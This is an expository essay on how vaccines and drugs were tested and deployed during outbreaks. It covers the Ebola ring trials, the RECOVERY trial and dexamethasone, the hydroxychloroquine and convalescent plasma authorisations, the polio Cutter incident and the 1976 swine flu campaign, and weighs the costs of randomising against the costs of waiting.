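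The researchers counted only cases that began ten or more days after randomisation. A person who fell ill on day 4 had almost certainly caught the virus before the vaccine could work. They stopped counting cases in vaccinated people after day 31, because by then ten days had passed since the delayed rings were vaccinated. Each ring therefore gave about three weeks of useful comparison.

*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) reports the final results from 98 rings randomised to immediate or delayed vaccination. In the first ten days there were 20 cases among eligible people in the immediate rings and 21 in the delayed rings, as expected if the two groups were equally exposed. From day 10, none of the 2,119 people vaccinated immediately fell ill, compared with 16 of the 3,096 eligible people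 in the delayed rings. This gives an efficacy of 100%, with a plausible range of 69% to 100%.

Randomisation had stopped at the end of July 2015, when only 90 of a planned 190 rings were ready to analyse. The rules allowed the trial to stop early if chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 0.27% of the time. The actual figure was 0.36%, just above the threshold. The independent board monitoring the data recommended stopping anyway, because no vaccinated person had fallen ill after day 10 and Guinea was running out of new cases. From then on, every ring received the vaccine immediately.

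### Did the trial show what it seemed to show?

The National Academies thought the headline figure was unreliable. About a third of eligible people in the immediate rings refused the vaccine or were away, and seven of them developed Ebola after day 10. The main analysis excluded these people but included everyone eligible in the delayed rings, even those who would have refused. If people who refused were at higher risk than those who accepted, this would make the vaccine look better than it was. Comparing everyone eligible in both groups avoids this problem and gives 7 cases in the immediate rings against 16 in the delayed rings. That is a 65% reduction, with an uncertainty range from 91% fewer cases to 47% more. The committee concluded that the vaccine probably gave some protection, but its true efficacy could be low or even zero.

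Kahn and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of a placebo. If researchers had offered the controls a dummy injection on the first day, they could have compared the people in each group who accepted an injection.

Henao-Restrepo and colleagues tried to approximate this comparison by counting only people in the delayed rings who had agreed on the first day to be vaccinated. Ten of them fell ill after day 10, compared with none of those vaccinated immediately, and the lower confidence limit for efficacy fell only from 69% to 64%. This is a good but incomplete reply, because 67% of eligible people in the immediate rings consented on the first day, compared with only 46% in the delayed rings. That gap is hard to explain if nobody knew their group before deciding, so the people who consented may still have differed between the two groups.

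The early cases give a rough idea of how much this matters. In the interim data, nine of the 2,014 vaccinated people in the immediate rings fell ill before day 10, too soon for the vaccine to have done much. Nine of the 1,021 eligible people who went unvaccinated also fell ill in that period, about twice the rate. The critics were therefore probably right that people who missed the vaccine were at higher risk, though some may have missed it because they were already sick. But even at the vaccinated group's lower risk, about eight of them should have fallen ill after day 10 if the vaccine were useless, and none did. Ebola cases come in clusters (one delayed ring had six), so a zero is less surprising than it would otherwise be, but it is still difficult to explain unless the vaccine works.

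Evidence from monkeys also suggests that the vaccine protects. So do the 19 rings from the pilot or after randomisation ended, in which none of 1,677 vaccinated people fell ill after day 10, but these add only a little because the epidemic was nearly over by then. *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure*, a report of an expert meeting, also treats the different analyses as agreeing on substantial protection despite the missed threshold. The size of the protection remained much less certain than its existence.

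The National Academies also argued that the board should have let randomisation continue. That would have added only 19 rings, even counting the pilot rings, a fifth of the number already in the trial. The lack of blood samples was a more serious omission. The researchers took none because working in the field was difficult, so they could not look for an antibody level associated with protection. About half of the 5,837 people vaccinated reported side effects, mostly mild. Doctors attributed two serious reactions to the vaccine, and both patients recovered.

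### Drug trials with and without an answer

Sissoko and colleagues gave favipiravir, an influenza drug, to 126 Ebola patients in Guinea between December 2014 and April 2015. The trial had no control arm, so they compared deaths with targets set in advance. Among adults and adolescents with less virus in their blood, 20% died, against a target of 30%. Among those with the most virus, 91% died, against a target of 85%. Both results were compatible with no effect, and the researchers drew no conclusion about whether the drug worked. They calculated that a trial would need 784 patients to settle the question for the group with less virus.

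A randomised trial of ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies, started in March 2015, when the epidemic was fading. It enrolled 72 of the planned 200 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *A randomized, controlled trial of ZMapp for ebola virus infection* (2016) reports that 8 of 36 patients died with ZMapp and 13 of 35 without it. The researchers calculated a 91.2% probability that ZMapp was better, short of the 97.5% they had required. Doctors following the empirical success rule would have adopted ZMapp, and in the next large outbreak researchers compared newer drugs against it.

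The Ebola outbreak in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DR Congo) began in August 2018. Doctors first gave experimental drugs to about 160 patients under WHO's framework for monitored emergency use, according to *Public health round-up* (2019). *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease* describes this as a bridge to a randomised trial called PALM, which opened within four months of the outbreak's start. PALM avoided the 2014 dispute over withholding experimental drugs from a control group, because every patient received one of the experimental drugs, assigned at random.

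Mulangu, Dodd and colleagues, in *A randomized, controlled trial of Ebola Virus Disease therapeutics*, and a news release on the results, NIH's *Investigational Drugs Reduce Risk of Death from Ebola Virus Disease* (2019), give these deaths within 28 days:

| Drug | Deaths | Death rate | With less virus at the start | With more virus at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZMapp | 84 of 169 | 50% | 25% | 85% |
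| Remdesivir | 93 of 175 | 53% | 29% | 86% |
| mAb114 | 61 of 174 | 35% | 10% | 70% |
| REGN-EB3 | 52 of 155 | 34% | 11% | 64% |

The trial added REGN-EB3 in January 2019, so that drug should be compared only with the 154 ZMapp patients enrolled from then on, 79 of whom died. In August 2019 the monitoring board reviewed data from the first 499 patients and advised giving new patients only mAb114 or REGN-EB3. mAb114 saved about one more life than ZMapp for every seven patients treated.

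PALM also shows how misleading a comparison with past patients can be. In West Africa, 22% of patients given ZMapp had died. If a doctor had given everyone REGN-EB3 and a third had died, comparing that with ZMapp's earlier record would have made the new drug look worse. REGN-EB3 was in fact much better, but only a comparison with patients given ZMapp in the same centres during the same months could show this.

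Because every patient in PALM received one of the trial drugs, the trial could not show whether ZMapp or remdesivir was better than ordinary care. *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease*, a later analysis that combined the randomised trials, found that the two antibodies that did best in PALM were superior to standard care, but it could not determine whether ZMapp was. PALM's drugs can be compared with standard care only through the ZMapp trial, which had 71 patients. If that trial had started six months earlier and enrolled its planned 200, doctors would have known much more.

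### Ervebo in DR Congo, 2018–2020

In the same outbreak, vaccination teams gave Ervebo to about 265,000 people between August 2018 and January 2020, mainly in rings around cases, without a control arm. The vaccine was not licensed until November 2019, but after the Guinea results few people would have defended making anyone wait 21 days for it. The National Academies had predicted this in 2017.

By late March 2019, the teams had vaccinated about 94,000 people, of whom 15 had fallen ill with Ebola ten or more days afterwards. WHO and Congolese researchers compared this with their estimate of the rate among unvaccinated people and put efficacy at 97.5%. In 2024, Meakin and colleagues estimated 84%, with a range of 70% to 92%, by comparing vaccination rates among people with suspected Ebola who tested positive and negative at treatment centres. This method reduces bias from differences in people's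 willingness to seek care, but it cannot remove bias from differences in their exposure to the virus.

Both estimates are consistent with the Guinea result and largely rule out the possibility that the vaccine does nothing, but they don't show whether it prevents five in six cases or nearly all of them. The rollout also could not establish with confidence how long protection lasts, or whether the vaccine makes the disease less deadly in people who still catch it. The second question became pressing in the Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026. The Ervebo rollout did not end the earlier outbreak quickly. Violence kept teams from reaching many contacts, and about 2,300 people died before it ended in June 2020.

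Going without randomisation was reasonable for Ervebo but is harder to defend for the second vaccine used in that outbreak, a two-dose product that no trial had tested against Ebola infection in people. According to *Protocol for a phase 3 trial to evaluate the effectiveness and safety*, a randomised trial was neither feasible nor ethical because of the continuing outbreak, local sensitivities and civil unrest. The researchers planned instead to compare people who tested positive and negative, as Meakin and colleagues did. PALM had randomised hundreds of gravely ill patients amid the same unrest, although it is easier to run a trial inside a treatment centre than across a city. The vaccine study began in November 2019, too late to include many cases.

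### Rwanda, 2024

On 27 September 2024, Rwanda announced its first outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola virus that often kills more than half of the people it infects. No vaccine was licensed, but the Sabin Vaccine Institute, an American non-profit, had a candidate that had protected monkeys, had gone through a small phase 1 trial, and was in phase 2 trials in Kenya and Uganda. The first 700 doses arrived on 5 October, and vaccination began the next day. Rwanda offered the vaccine to health workers, who made up most of the patients, without assigning any of them to wait. In all, about 1,700 people received it.

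The outbreak ended in December with 66 cases and 15 deaths, a death rate of 23%. This is low for Marburg, but it is almost no evidence of whether the vaccine worked, because Rwanda also found cases quickly, put patients in intensive care and gave many of them remdesivir and an experimental antibody. Infection control in the affected hospitals also improved in the same weeks as the vaccinations. The campaign did provide enough safety data, by the rule of thumb in the first section, to rule out unseen harms more common than about one in 570.

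With hindsight, Rwanda lost little by not randomising, because too few cases remained for any trial to measure efficacy. Laboratories had confirmed 58 of the 66 cases by 10 October, four days after vaccination began. Several of the remaining eight people had probably been infected before they could have been vaccinated.

But nobody knew this on 6 October. If the outbreak had grown to hundreds of cases, Rwanda would have been using a vaccine that might not work, with no comparison group to show whether it did. Doses were also scarce at first, so allocating the first 700 by lottery would have made few health workers wait longer. Hospitals treating Marburg patients needed their most at-risk staff protected first, but officials could have vaccinated those workers at once and randomised the rest.

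### Uganda, 2025

In September 2022, Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, another relative of Ebola virus, against which Ervebo is not thought to work. Researchers wanted to run a ring trial of three candidate vaccines, but the first doses arrived 79 days after the declaration, when the last patient had already gone home. Afterwards, Ugandan researchers and WHO kept working on the protocol and approvals, and stored doses of one candidate in the country.

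Uganda declared a new Sudan virus outbreak on 30 January 2025 and began a randomised ring trial on 3 February, with vaccination delayed by 21 days in the comparison group, as in Guinea. The first ring consisted of about 40 people connected to a nurse who had died. No earlier vaccine trial had started so soon after an Ebola outbreak was declared. The trial could start quickly without weakening the evidence because the preparatory work was done before anyone fell ill.

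The outbreak was over by late April, with 14 confirmed and probable cases. The trial showed that researchers can randomise from the first week, but it could not show whether the vaccine works. The Guinea protocol called for 190 rings to reliably detect an efficacy of 70%. Guinea had 476 cases during the trial period, but these led to only 117 rings because teams could not form a ring around every patient. At that rate, 190 rings would take nearly 800 cases, which is more than in any single recorded outbreak of Sudan virus, though possibly fewer than in all of them combined.

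Fewer could be enough to show that a very effective vaccine works, as they were for Ervebo. *The ring vaccination trial* also points out that such a trial can pause when an outbreak ends and resume in the next one, adding new rings to the old. For viruses that cause small outbreaks, that may be the only way to measure efficacy in a randomised trial. The health ministry in each new outbreak has to use the same vaccine and rules, and to accept a delayed-vaccination group again even though the earlier rings have not yet shown whether the vaccine works.

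## COVID-19 drugs: emergency use and randomised trials

Outbreaks of Sudan virus have had too few patients to test a vaccine, but there were more than enough COVID-19 patients to test drugs. In early April 2020, British hospitals alone were admitting nearly 3,000 people a day. American doctors gave most of the promising drugs outside trials, while British hospitals enrolled thousands of patients in a single randomised trial.

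### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a trial. FDA (2020) later described the evidence behind that decision. The drugs stopped the virus in laboratory dishes, at concentrations that seemed achievable with safe doses. A brief report on 100 patients in China described faster improvement than in a control group, but gave no details of the controls. In France, 20 treated patients had less virus after six days than a non-randomised comparison group. Doctors also knew the drugs' side effects well from decades of use.

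President Trump had praised the drugs on 19 March, and BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* reports that critics accused the FDA of giving in to him. But the evidence arguably met the law's "may be effective" standard.

Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely. In *Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine Prescribing Patterns by Provider Specialty*, Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues (2020) counted about 75,600 new prescriptions in March from specialists who rarely prescribe them, up from about 1,100 in February. *Repeated cross-sectional analysis of hydroxychloroquine deimplementation in the AHA COVID-19 CVD Registry* reports that 55% of COVID-19 inpatients at 85 American hospitals received hydroxychloroquine in March and April. In *Hydroxychloroquine and tocilizumab therapy in COVID-19 patients*, 68% of the patients who took hydroxychloroquine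 started it after the authorisation. This does not show that the authorisation increased use, because hospitals were also admitting more patients each week.

Three days before the FDA acted, British doctors began randomising patients to hydroxychloroquine or usual care in the RECOVERY trial. Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) reported that 421 of 1,561 patients given the drug died within 28 days (27.0%), compared with 790 of 3,155 given usual care (25.0%). The true effect could plausibly have been anything from 3% fewer deaths to 23% more, which ruled out a worthwhile benefit but did not prove harm.

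The trial nearly stopped before reaching that answer. On 22 May, *The Lancet* published a study of hospital records from around the world that linked hydroxychloroquine to a 34% higher death rate. WHO paused the drug in its own trial, Solidarity, for more than a week, and the British regulator told RECOVERY to stop enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine immediately. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022) describe in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* how the independent experts who could see the interim results spent a holiday weekend persuading the regulator to let enrolment continue. Within two weeks *The Lancet* had retracted the study, because the company that supplied the records would not let outside auditors examine them. RECOVERY announced its result on 5 June.

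The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, partly because of the RECOVERY result and partly because its scientists had found a mistake in the original laboratory argument. Researchers had compared the amount of drug that builds up in lung tissue with the concentration in the fluid around infected cells in a dish. They should have used the concentration of free drug outside the cells in the lung, which is far lower. The authorised doses were therefore unlikely to affect the virus, and a dose high enough to do so would be toxic. A small Brazilian trial of chloroquine, summarised in *Current COVID-19 treatments*, had already pointed to that danger when 16 of 41 patients on a high dose died, compared with 6 of 40 on a lower one.

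Most American hospitals had stopped using hydroxychloroquine by then. Only 4.8% of inpatients in the 85 hospitals received it in May and June. Their doctors were probably reacting to safety warnings and non-randomised studies. They reached the right conclusion, but they relied on the kind of evidence that had misled them in March.

Many researchers randomised patients, but in trials too small to be useful. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* combined 28 trials with about 10,300 patients. RECOVERY and Solidarity supplied nearly two-thirds of the patients, while the 14 unpublished trials averaged 93. In Solidarity's interim results, 10.2% of patients given hydroxychloroquine died, compared with 8.9% of their controls, according to *Remdesivir in treating hospitalized patients with COVID-19*.

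### Convalescent plasma

Doctors have used plasma from recovered patients against infections for more than a century. In April 2020, the FDA opened an expanded-access programme to give this plasma to COVID-19 patients. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, ran the programme, which had no control arm. About 105,000 patients had enrolled by the end of August, and about 94,000 of them received plasma.

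Among the first 20,000 patients, treated by 11 June, fewer than 1% had a serious transfusion reaction, which was useful evidence on safety. To look for a benefit, the researchers compared patients by the antibody level of the plasma they had received. Of those given plasma rich in antibodies, 8.9% died within a week, compared with 13.7% of those given plasma with few. Doctors had not known the antibody levels when they chose the plasma, so this comparison was fairer than most. But it could not show whether either kind was better than no plasma.

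On 23 August the FDA authorised plasma for hospital patients. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that plasma would save 35 of every 100 people with COVID-19. In fact, the death rate within a week was 13.7% with weaker plasma and 8.9% with stronger plasma, which is a 35% relative reduction but only about 5 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Hahn accepted criticism of his claim the next day.

From late May 2020 to January 2021, RECOVERY enrolled patients to test plasma. Of 5,795 patients assigned to plasma, 24% died within 28 days, the same share as among 5,763 patients on usual care. The plausible range for plasma's effect was from 7% fewer deaths to 7% more. The trial enrolled about an eighth as many patients as the American programme treated. If that programme had randomised its first 12,000 patients, it could have had the answer by July 2020, before the authorisation. Many of its hospitals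 had no research staff, which would have made a trial harder to run, though less so for one as simple as RECOVERY. American trials of plasma struggled to recruit, partly because patients could get plasma without joining a trial.

Plasma had some benefit when given early. In a later American trial of 1,181 outpatients, 2.9% of those given antibody-rich plasma soon after falling ill went on to need hospital care, compared with 6.3% of controls. The programme had given plasma mainly to people who were already too sick to benefit. In December 2021, the FDA restricted the authorisation to patients with weakened immune systems.

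### How RECOVERY recruited so quickly

RECOVERY is a platform trial, which tests several treatments against a shared control arm and can add or drop treatments as it runs. Its investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, submitted it for approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. By 3 April, 132 hospitals had joined. At the April peak they were enrolling more than 400 patients a day.

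Buccheri, James and colleagues (2025), in *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, attribute much of this speed to how little work the trial required of hospital staff. Staff took 20 minutes of training, gave each patient a three-page leaflet and filled in a one-page online form. They filled in a second form when the patient died or went home, or after 28 days. National health records supplied most of the other data, including deaths after a transfer to another hospital. The trial used no placebo, but knowing who received which drug is much less likely to bias a result when the outcome is death.

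A computer assigned each patient to usual care or to one of the drugs the hospital had in stock and the doctor considered suitable. The investigators wanted about 2,000 patients on each drug and 4,000 on usual care, or 12,000 in total for four drugs. Four separate trials with groups of equal size would have needed about 21,300 patients to measure the effects as precisely.

Britain's chief medical officers also helped by asking hospitals to enrol patients in a few national trials and strongly discouraging doctors from giving unproven drugs outside them. Most patients could therefore get hydroxychloroquine only by joining a trial, where they might be randomly assigned not to receive it.

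### Dexamethasone

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that dampens the immune system. On 16 June 2020, the University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) announced that it saved lives, 89 days after RECOVERY enrolled its first patient. British hospitals adopted it the same day. These are the final results, from Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021):

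| Breathing support at the start | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care | Death rate, adjusted for age (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) | 36% lower (19% to 49% lower) |
| Oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) | 18% lower (6% to 28% lower) |
| None | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) | 19% higher (8% lower to 55% higher) |
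| All patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) | 17% lower (7% to 25% lower) |

Dexamethasone saved about one life for every eight patients on ventilators and one for every 24 on oxygen alone. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen, and may have harmed them. One explanation is that the virus causes most of the damage early in the illness, when patients need their immune defences, while an excessive immune reaction causes more of it later.

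The RECOVERY trial later found that higher doses of corticosteroids harmed patients who were short of oxygen but did not need a machine to help them breathe, according to *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*.

### The cost of waiting for dexamethasone

Before June 2020, many guidelines advised against giving steroids for COVID-19, and only 8% of the usual-care patients in RECOVERY received one. The advice rested on weak studies of influenza and of SARS, a related coronavirus disease, and some better evidence favoured steroids. In February 2020, Spanish researchers had reported a randomised trial of dexamethasone in 277 ventilated patients whose lungs had failed for reasons other than COVID-19. Within 60 days, 21% of the treated patients had died, compared with 36% of the controls. A doctor treating a ventilated COVID-19 patient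 that March therefore had good reason to try the drug.

Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, estimated that dexamethasone saved 260 lives in Britain in the month after the trial result was announced, or about 37 per 1,000 patients admitted. Nearly 115,000 people had entered hospital with COVID-19 by 8 June. At the same rate, giving the drug from the start to everyone on oxygen or a ventilator would have saved about 4,300 of them. This is a rough upper limit on the number of lives Britain lost by waiting for the trial result before using dexamethasone.

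That figure is an upper limit, partly because nobody knew in March which patients to treat. Giving dexamethasone to everyone might have killed some patients who did not need oxygen. Doctors willing to act on such weak evidence would probably also have given hydroxychloroquine, and its apparent harm, if real, would have offset some of the benefit.

RECOVERY enrolled only about 15% of eligible patients, with rates at individual hospitals ranging from 3% to 80%. Knowlson and Torgerson also estimate that if every hospital had enrolled half of its eligible patients, the trial could have finished recruiting by 1 April and reported on 9 April, saving about 2,880 more lives by mid-July. *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials* repeats the figure as nearly 3,000.

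That timetable is too optimistic. Only 30 hospitals had enrolled anyone by 31 March. The trial also measured deaths within 28 days, so the last patients' results would not have been complete until 29 April. More than 22,000 of the patients Knowlson and Torgerson hoped to help would have entered hospital by then, according to their own admission figures. Correcting for this alone reduces the estimate to about 2,000 lives at most.

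Even so, Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues (2025), in *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, estimate that two research nurses in each hospital to improve recruitment would have brought a net benefit of £14 million, though their estimate relies on the same timetable.

A shorter delay came at the end of the trial. On 28 May, Sandercock and colleagues could see 14% fewer deaths with dexamethasone, a result that would count as statistically significant in most trials. But they had decided to recommend stopping early only if the evidence was much stronger, and they also saw signs of serious harm in patients not receiving oxygen, so they waited for complete data. At Knowlson and Torgerson's rate, at least 160 people in Britain probably died because of the 19-day wait for the announcement. But because of that wait, doctors learned from the announcement which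 patients to treat.

WHO did not recommend steroids until September, after researchers had pooled seven trials. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* points out that the pooled result depended heavily on RECOVERY, that none of the other six trials found a difference in deaths on its own, and that steroid trials stopped once RECOVERY's results were released.

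Learning that dexamethasone worked saved far more lives than were lost by waiting for the evidence, because a larger wave followed. NHS England estimated that the drug had saved 22,000 lives in Britain by March 2021. Knowlson and Torgerson's rate would give a little over half that number, which is still more than twice the most lives that earlier use could have saved in the first wave.

Estimates of the deaths caused by acting too early are no more reliable. In 2024, French researchers estimated that hydroxychloroquine had killed about 17,000 hospital patients in six countries. The journal retracted the paper within months because of problems with the data.

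### Paxlovid

Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral pill, is a stronger case against waiting because trial results had already shown that it worked. On 5 November 2021, Pfizer announced interim results in unvaccinated people at high risk who had started treatment within three days of their first symptoms. Of 389 given Paxlovid, 3 went into hospital and none died. Of 385 given a placebo, 27 went into hospital and 7 died. The trial stopped enrolling because the benefit was so clear. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation on 16 November and the FDA granted it on 22 December, 47 days after the announcement. During those 47 days, almost no American outside a trial could get the drug, even though researchers thought it wrong to give another volunteer a placebo.

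About 60,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in those 47 days, but Paxlovid could have saved only a small fraction of them. The first American shipment was 65,000 courses. If all of these had gone in November to patients like those in the trial, they would have prevented about 1,200 deaths. This figure overstates the harm from the delay, because other patients took the same pills in January, when they were still scarce. A delay does the most harm when the drug is already in stock, as dexamethasone was.

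Regulators check interim results because a drug's apparent benefit can shrink as more data arrive, as happened with molnupiravir, another antiviral pill. In October 2021, Merck announced that the drug had halved the risk of hospital admission or death, from 14.1% to 7.3%. By the end of the trial, the reduction was 30%. A British trial of about 25,000 people, most of them vaccinated, later found no reduction.

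Paxlovid's interim result was much stronger, and because enrolment had closed, waiting could add little evidence about whether the drug worked. The FDA still had to check Pfizer's data and manufacturing, and Paxlovid interacts dangerously with many common medicines. But the agency could have released the first courses to the patients at highest risk, under close supervision, while it finished its checks.

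### How many plausible drugs worked

In its first two years, RECOVERY tested 14 treatments in adults and published results for ten. Four reduced deaths, at least in some patients: dexamethasone, two other drugs that suppress the immune system (tocilizumab and baricitinib), and a combination of two laboratory-made antibodies. The other six did not reduce deaths: hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir–ritonavir, azithromycin, convalescent plasma, colchicine and aspirin.

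The Solidarity trial tested four drugs in 14,221 patients. *Remdesivir and three other drugs for hospitalised patients with COVID-19* (2022) reports that the trial dropped hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir and interferon as ineffective. Among patients not already on a ventilator, 11.9% of those given remdesivir died, compared with 13.5% of controls.

Five of the 12 different drugs in these two trials helped at least some patients. That is better than the 90% failure rate that London and colleagues cite for new treatments, but the sample was small and unusual, as experts had picked these drugs from hundreds of candidates. The successes were also related, since the benefit from dexamethasone made it more likely that other drugs that calm the immune system would work. Plausibility was a poor guide to which drugs would succeed. In spring 2020, American doctors gave hydroxychloroquine to most of their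 patients, while many guidelines advised against steroids. *Medication Use Patterns in Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19 in California* reports that only 4% of inpatients had received dexamethasone before May, compared with more than 40% for hydroxychloroquine by early April.

Randomising patients did not delay their access to these drugs. RECOVERY gave dexamethasone to about 2,000 patients when few others could get it. At the rates the trial measured, the drug saved about 94 of the patients assigned to it who were on oxygen or ventilators, and would have saved about 190 more if the controls in those two groups had received it. But the controls received the same care as patients outside the trial, so joining did not deprive them of a treatment they would otherwise have had.

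Speed and randomisation conflict when a drug is plentiful and doctors are ready to give it to everyone, because the control group then goes without a drug it could have had. This was the case with hydroxychloroquine in American hospitals, although the controls would have lost nothing by going without it. Britain's linked health records made a fast trial easier but were not essential, since the Solidarity trial enrolled patients at 454 hospitals in 35 countries through a website, taking a few minutes per patient.

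## Earlier rollouts: polio, swine influenza, AIDS drugs and the 2009 influenza vaccine

Researchers had to enrol more than a million children to find out whether Jonas Salk's vaccine prevented polio, because the disease was rare. American parents widely feared it in the early 1950s, but it struck only about 50 people in 100,000 each year. RECOVERY could test a drug on a few thousand patients because about a quarter of them died within 28 days.

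### Polio, 1955

Salk's vaccine was poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. As Meier recounts in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*, the charity that ran the 1954 trial planned to vaccinate second-graders and compare them with the first and third grades. Several health departments refused to join a trial without a placebo, because a doctor who knew a child was vaccinated might be slower to diagnose polio. Others doubted that parents would risk their child getting salt water instead of vaccine. The two sides compromised by using each design in about half of the areas.

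| Group | Children | Paralytic cases | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo areas: vaccine | 200,745 | 33 | 16 |
| Placebo areas: placebo | 201,229 | 115 | 57 |
| Placebo areas: not injected | 338,778 | 121 | 36 |
| Other areas: vaccinated second-graders | 221,998 | 38 | 17 |
| Other areas: first and third grades | 725,173 | 330 | 46 |

Efficacy against paralysis was 71% in the placebo areas and 62% in the others. The second figure is probably too low because the vaccinated children were at higher risk than the children they were compared with. Families who volunteered tended to be better off, and their children were more prone to polio because fewer of them had been exposed to the virus in infancy, when they still had some protection. The first and third grades, used for comparison, included many lower-risk children whose parents would have refused the vaccine. Critics suspected the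 opposite bias in the Guinea Ebola trial.

The trial provided excellent evidence about the vaccine it tested, but Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, made none of that vaccine. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), each lot for the trial had to pass safety tests in the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories. In early 1954, two of the first six lots failed the government's tests and two more failed the manufacturers' own, so the charity postponed the trial for four weeks. It used vaccine from only the two largest producers to reduce variation between manufacturers.

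Researchers announced the results of the polio vaccine trial on 12 April 1955, and the health secretary licensed six manufacturers the same day. Government scientists released most lots after reading the companies' records. They had finished testing about half the lots for live virus in cell cultures, and had finished the monkey tests on only six lots. The records covered only the lots that companies wanted to sell. Officials learned afterwards that manufacturers had often found live virus in lots after the formaldehyde should have killed it.

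On 26 April, officials heard of six vaccinated children with polio, all of whom had received Cutter's vaccine. Cutter recalled the vaccine the next day, and on 7 May the Surgeon General suspended all polio vaccination. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases linked to Cutter's vaccine, of which 158 were paralytic and 11 fatal. Of the 204 people, 79 had been vaccinated, 105 were relatives of vaccinated children and 20 were other people in their communities. Two lots given to 44,000 children accounted for 67 cases, or one for every 660 children.

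*The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's history of the affair, lists several causes. Manufacturers did not fully understand how formaldehyde killed the virus, the safety tests were insensitive, one of the three virus strains was extremely virulent, and a seemingly trivial change of filter had enormous consequences. Testing every lot in three laboratories, as in 1954, might have caught these problems, but a larger efficacy trial would not have. The delay for testing would also have done little harm in April, because polio epidemics came in summer.

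Officials began clearing vaccine again on 13 May, but under stricter tests the factories released only about 1.8 million doses between late May and 8 July. The vaccine already given protected many children. In the 11 states and New York City that sent figures to Langmuir and colleagues, about 3 in 100,000 vaccinated children became paralysed that season, compared with 13 in 100,000 unvaccinated children. If that difference held for all 5.4 million people vaccinated in the spring, the vaccine prevented more than 500 cases of paralysis, over three times as many as Cutter's lots caused. These children had not been randomly assigned to vaccination, but paralysis also fell sharply at ages seven and eight, the ages at which most children had been offered the vaccine, and not at the ages on either side.

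### Swine influenza, 1976

In early 1976, an influenza virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Few people under 50 had antibodies against it, but doctors found no cases in the surrounding towns. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, consulted his expert advisers on 10 March. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg interviewed many of those involved for their 1978 study. Its chapter *Sencer Decides* reports that most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none of them said so at the meeting.

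One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of giving it to everybody, but got no answer. Sencer's staff had already dismissed storing it, because the vaccine took two weeks to protect people and air travellers could spread influenza across the country sooner. Sencer then wrote a memo that presented the choice as "go or no go" and proposed immunising 213 million people in three months. President Ford agreed to the proposal.

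Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain that the decision was urgent because manufacturers grew the virus in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have halted production for months. Neustadt and Fineberg object, in their chapter *Reflections*, that this deadline applied only to making the vaccine. The government could have ordered it in March and waited to decide whether to use it. They suggest that a second outbreak of a set size could have triggered vaccination automatically. Leading sceptics told them that a campaign could have been planned and people vaccinated within two months of such an outbreak.

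They also criticise Sencer for never spelling out the assumptions behind his plan, such as that one dose per person would be enough and that no law on liability would be needed. Both proved wrong. Children did not respond to a single dose, and manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them against injury claims. Their fear had some basis, since a jury had held Cutter liable even though it found that the company had not been negligent. Sencer and Millar think the manufacturers' demand for protection convinced many people that something was wrong with the vaccine.

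Clinics vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, usually temporary. Early data suggested that it was about seven times as common among the vaccinated, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December, and the pandemic never arrived. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a historical review, puts the excess at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which comes to roughly 450 cases.

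Preparing for a pandemic was still reasonable. The virus of 1918 had killed more than 400 in every 100,000 Americans, according to Sencer's memo. If a new pandemic had killed only 10 in 100,000, or 21,300 people, and vaccinating everyone had prevented 60% of those deaths, the vaccine would have saved 12,780 lives. Vaccinating everyone would also have caused about 2,130 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and, if one in 20 of those patients died, about 107 deaths. On these figures, mass vaccination would have prevented more deaths than it caused, on average, if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.8%. The lowest private guesses of that chance in March were more than twice as high, and nobody yet knew about the risk of the syndrome.

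By October, eight months had passed without a second outbreak, including the southern hemisphere's winter, and the chance of a pandemic may well have fallen below 0.8%. When officials reviewed the programme in June and July, they still described the probability as unknown, which gave Ford no reason to change course. If he had committed only to making the vaccine, someone would have had to estimate the odds again before using it.

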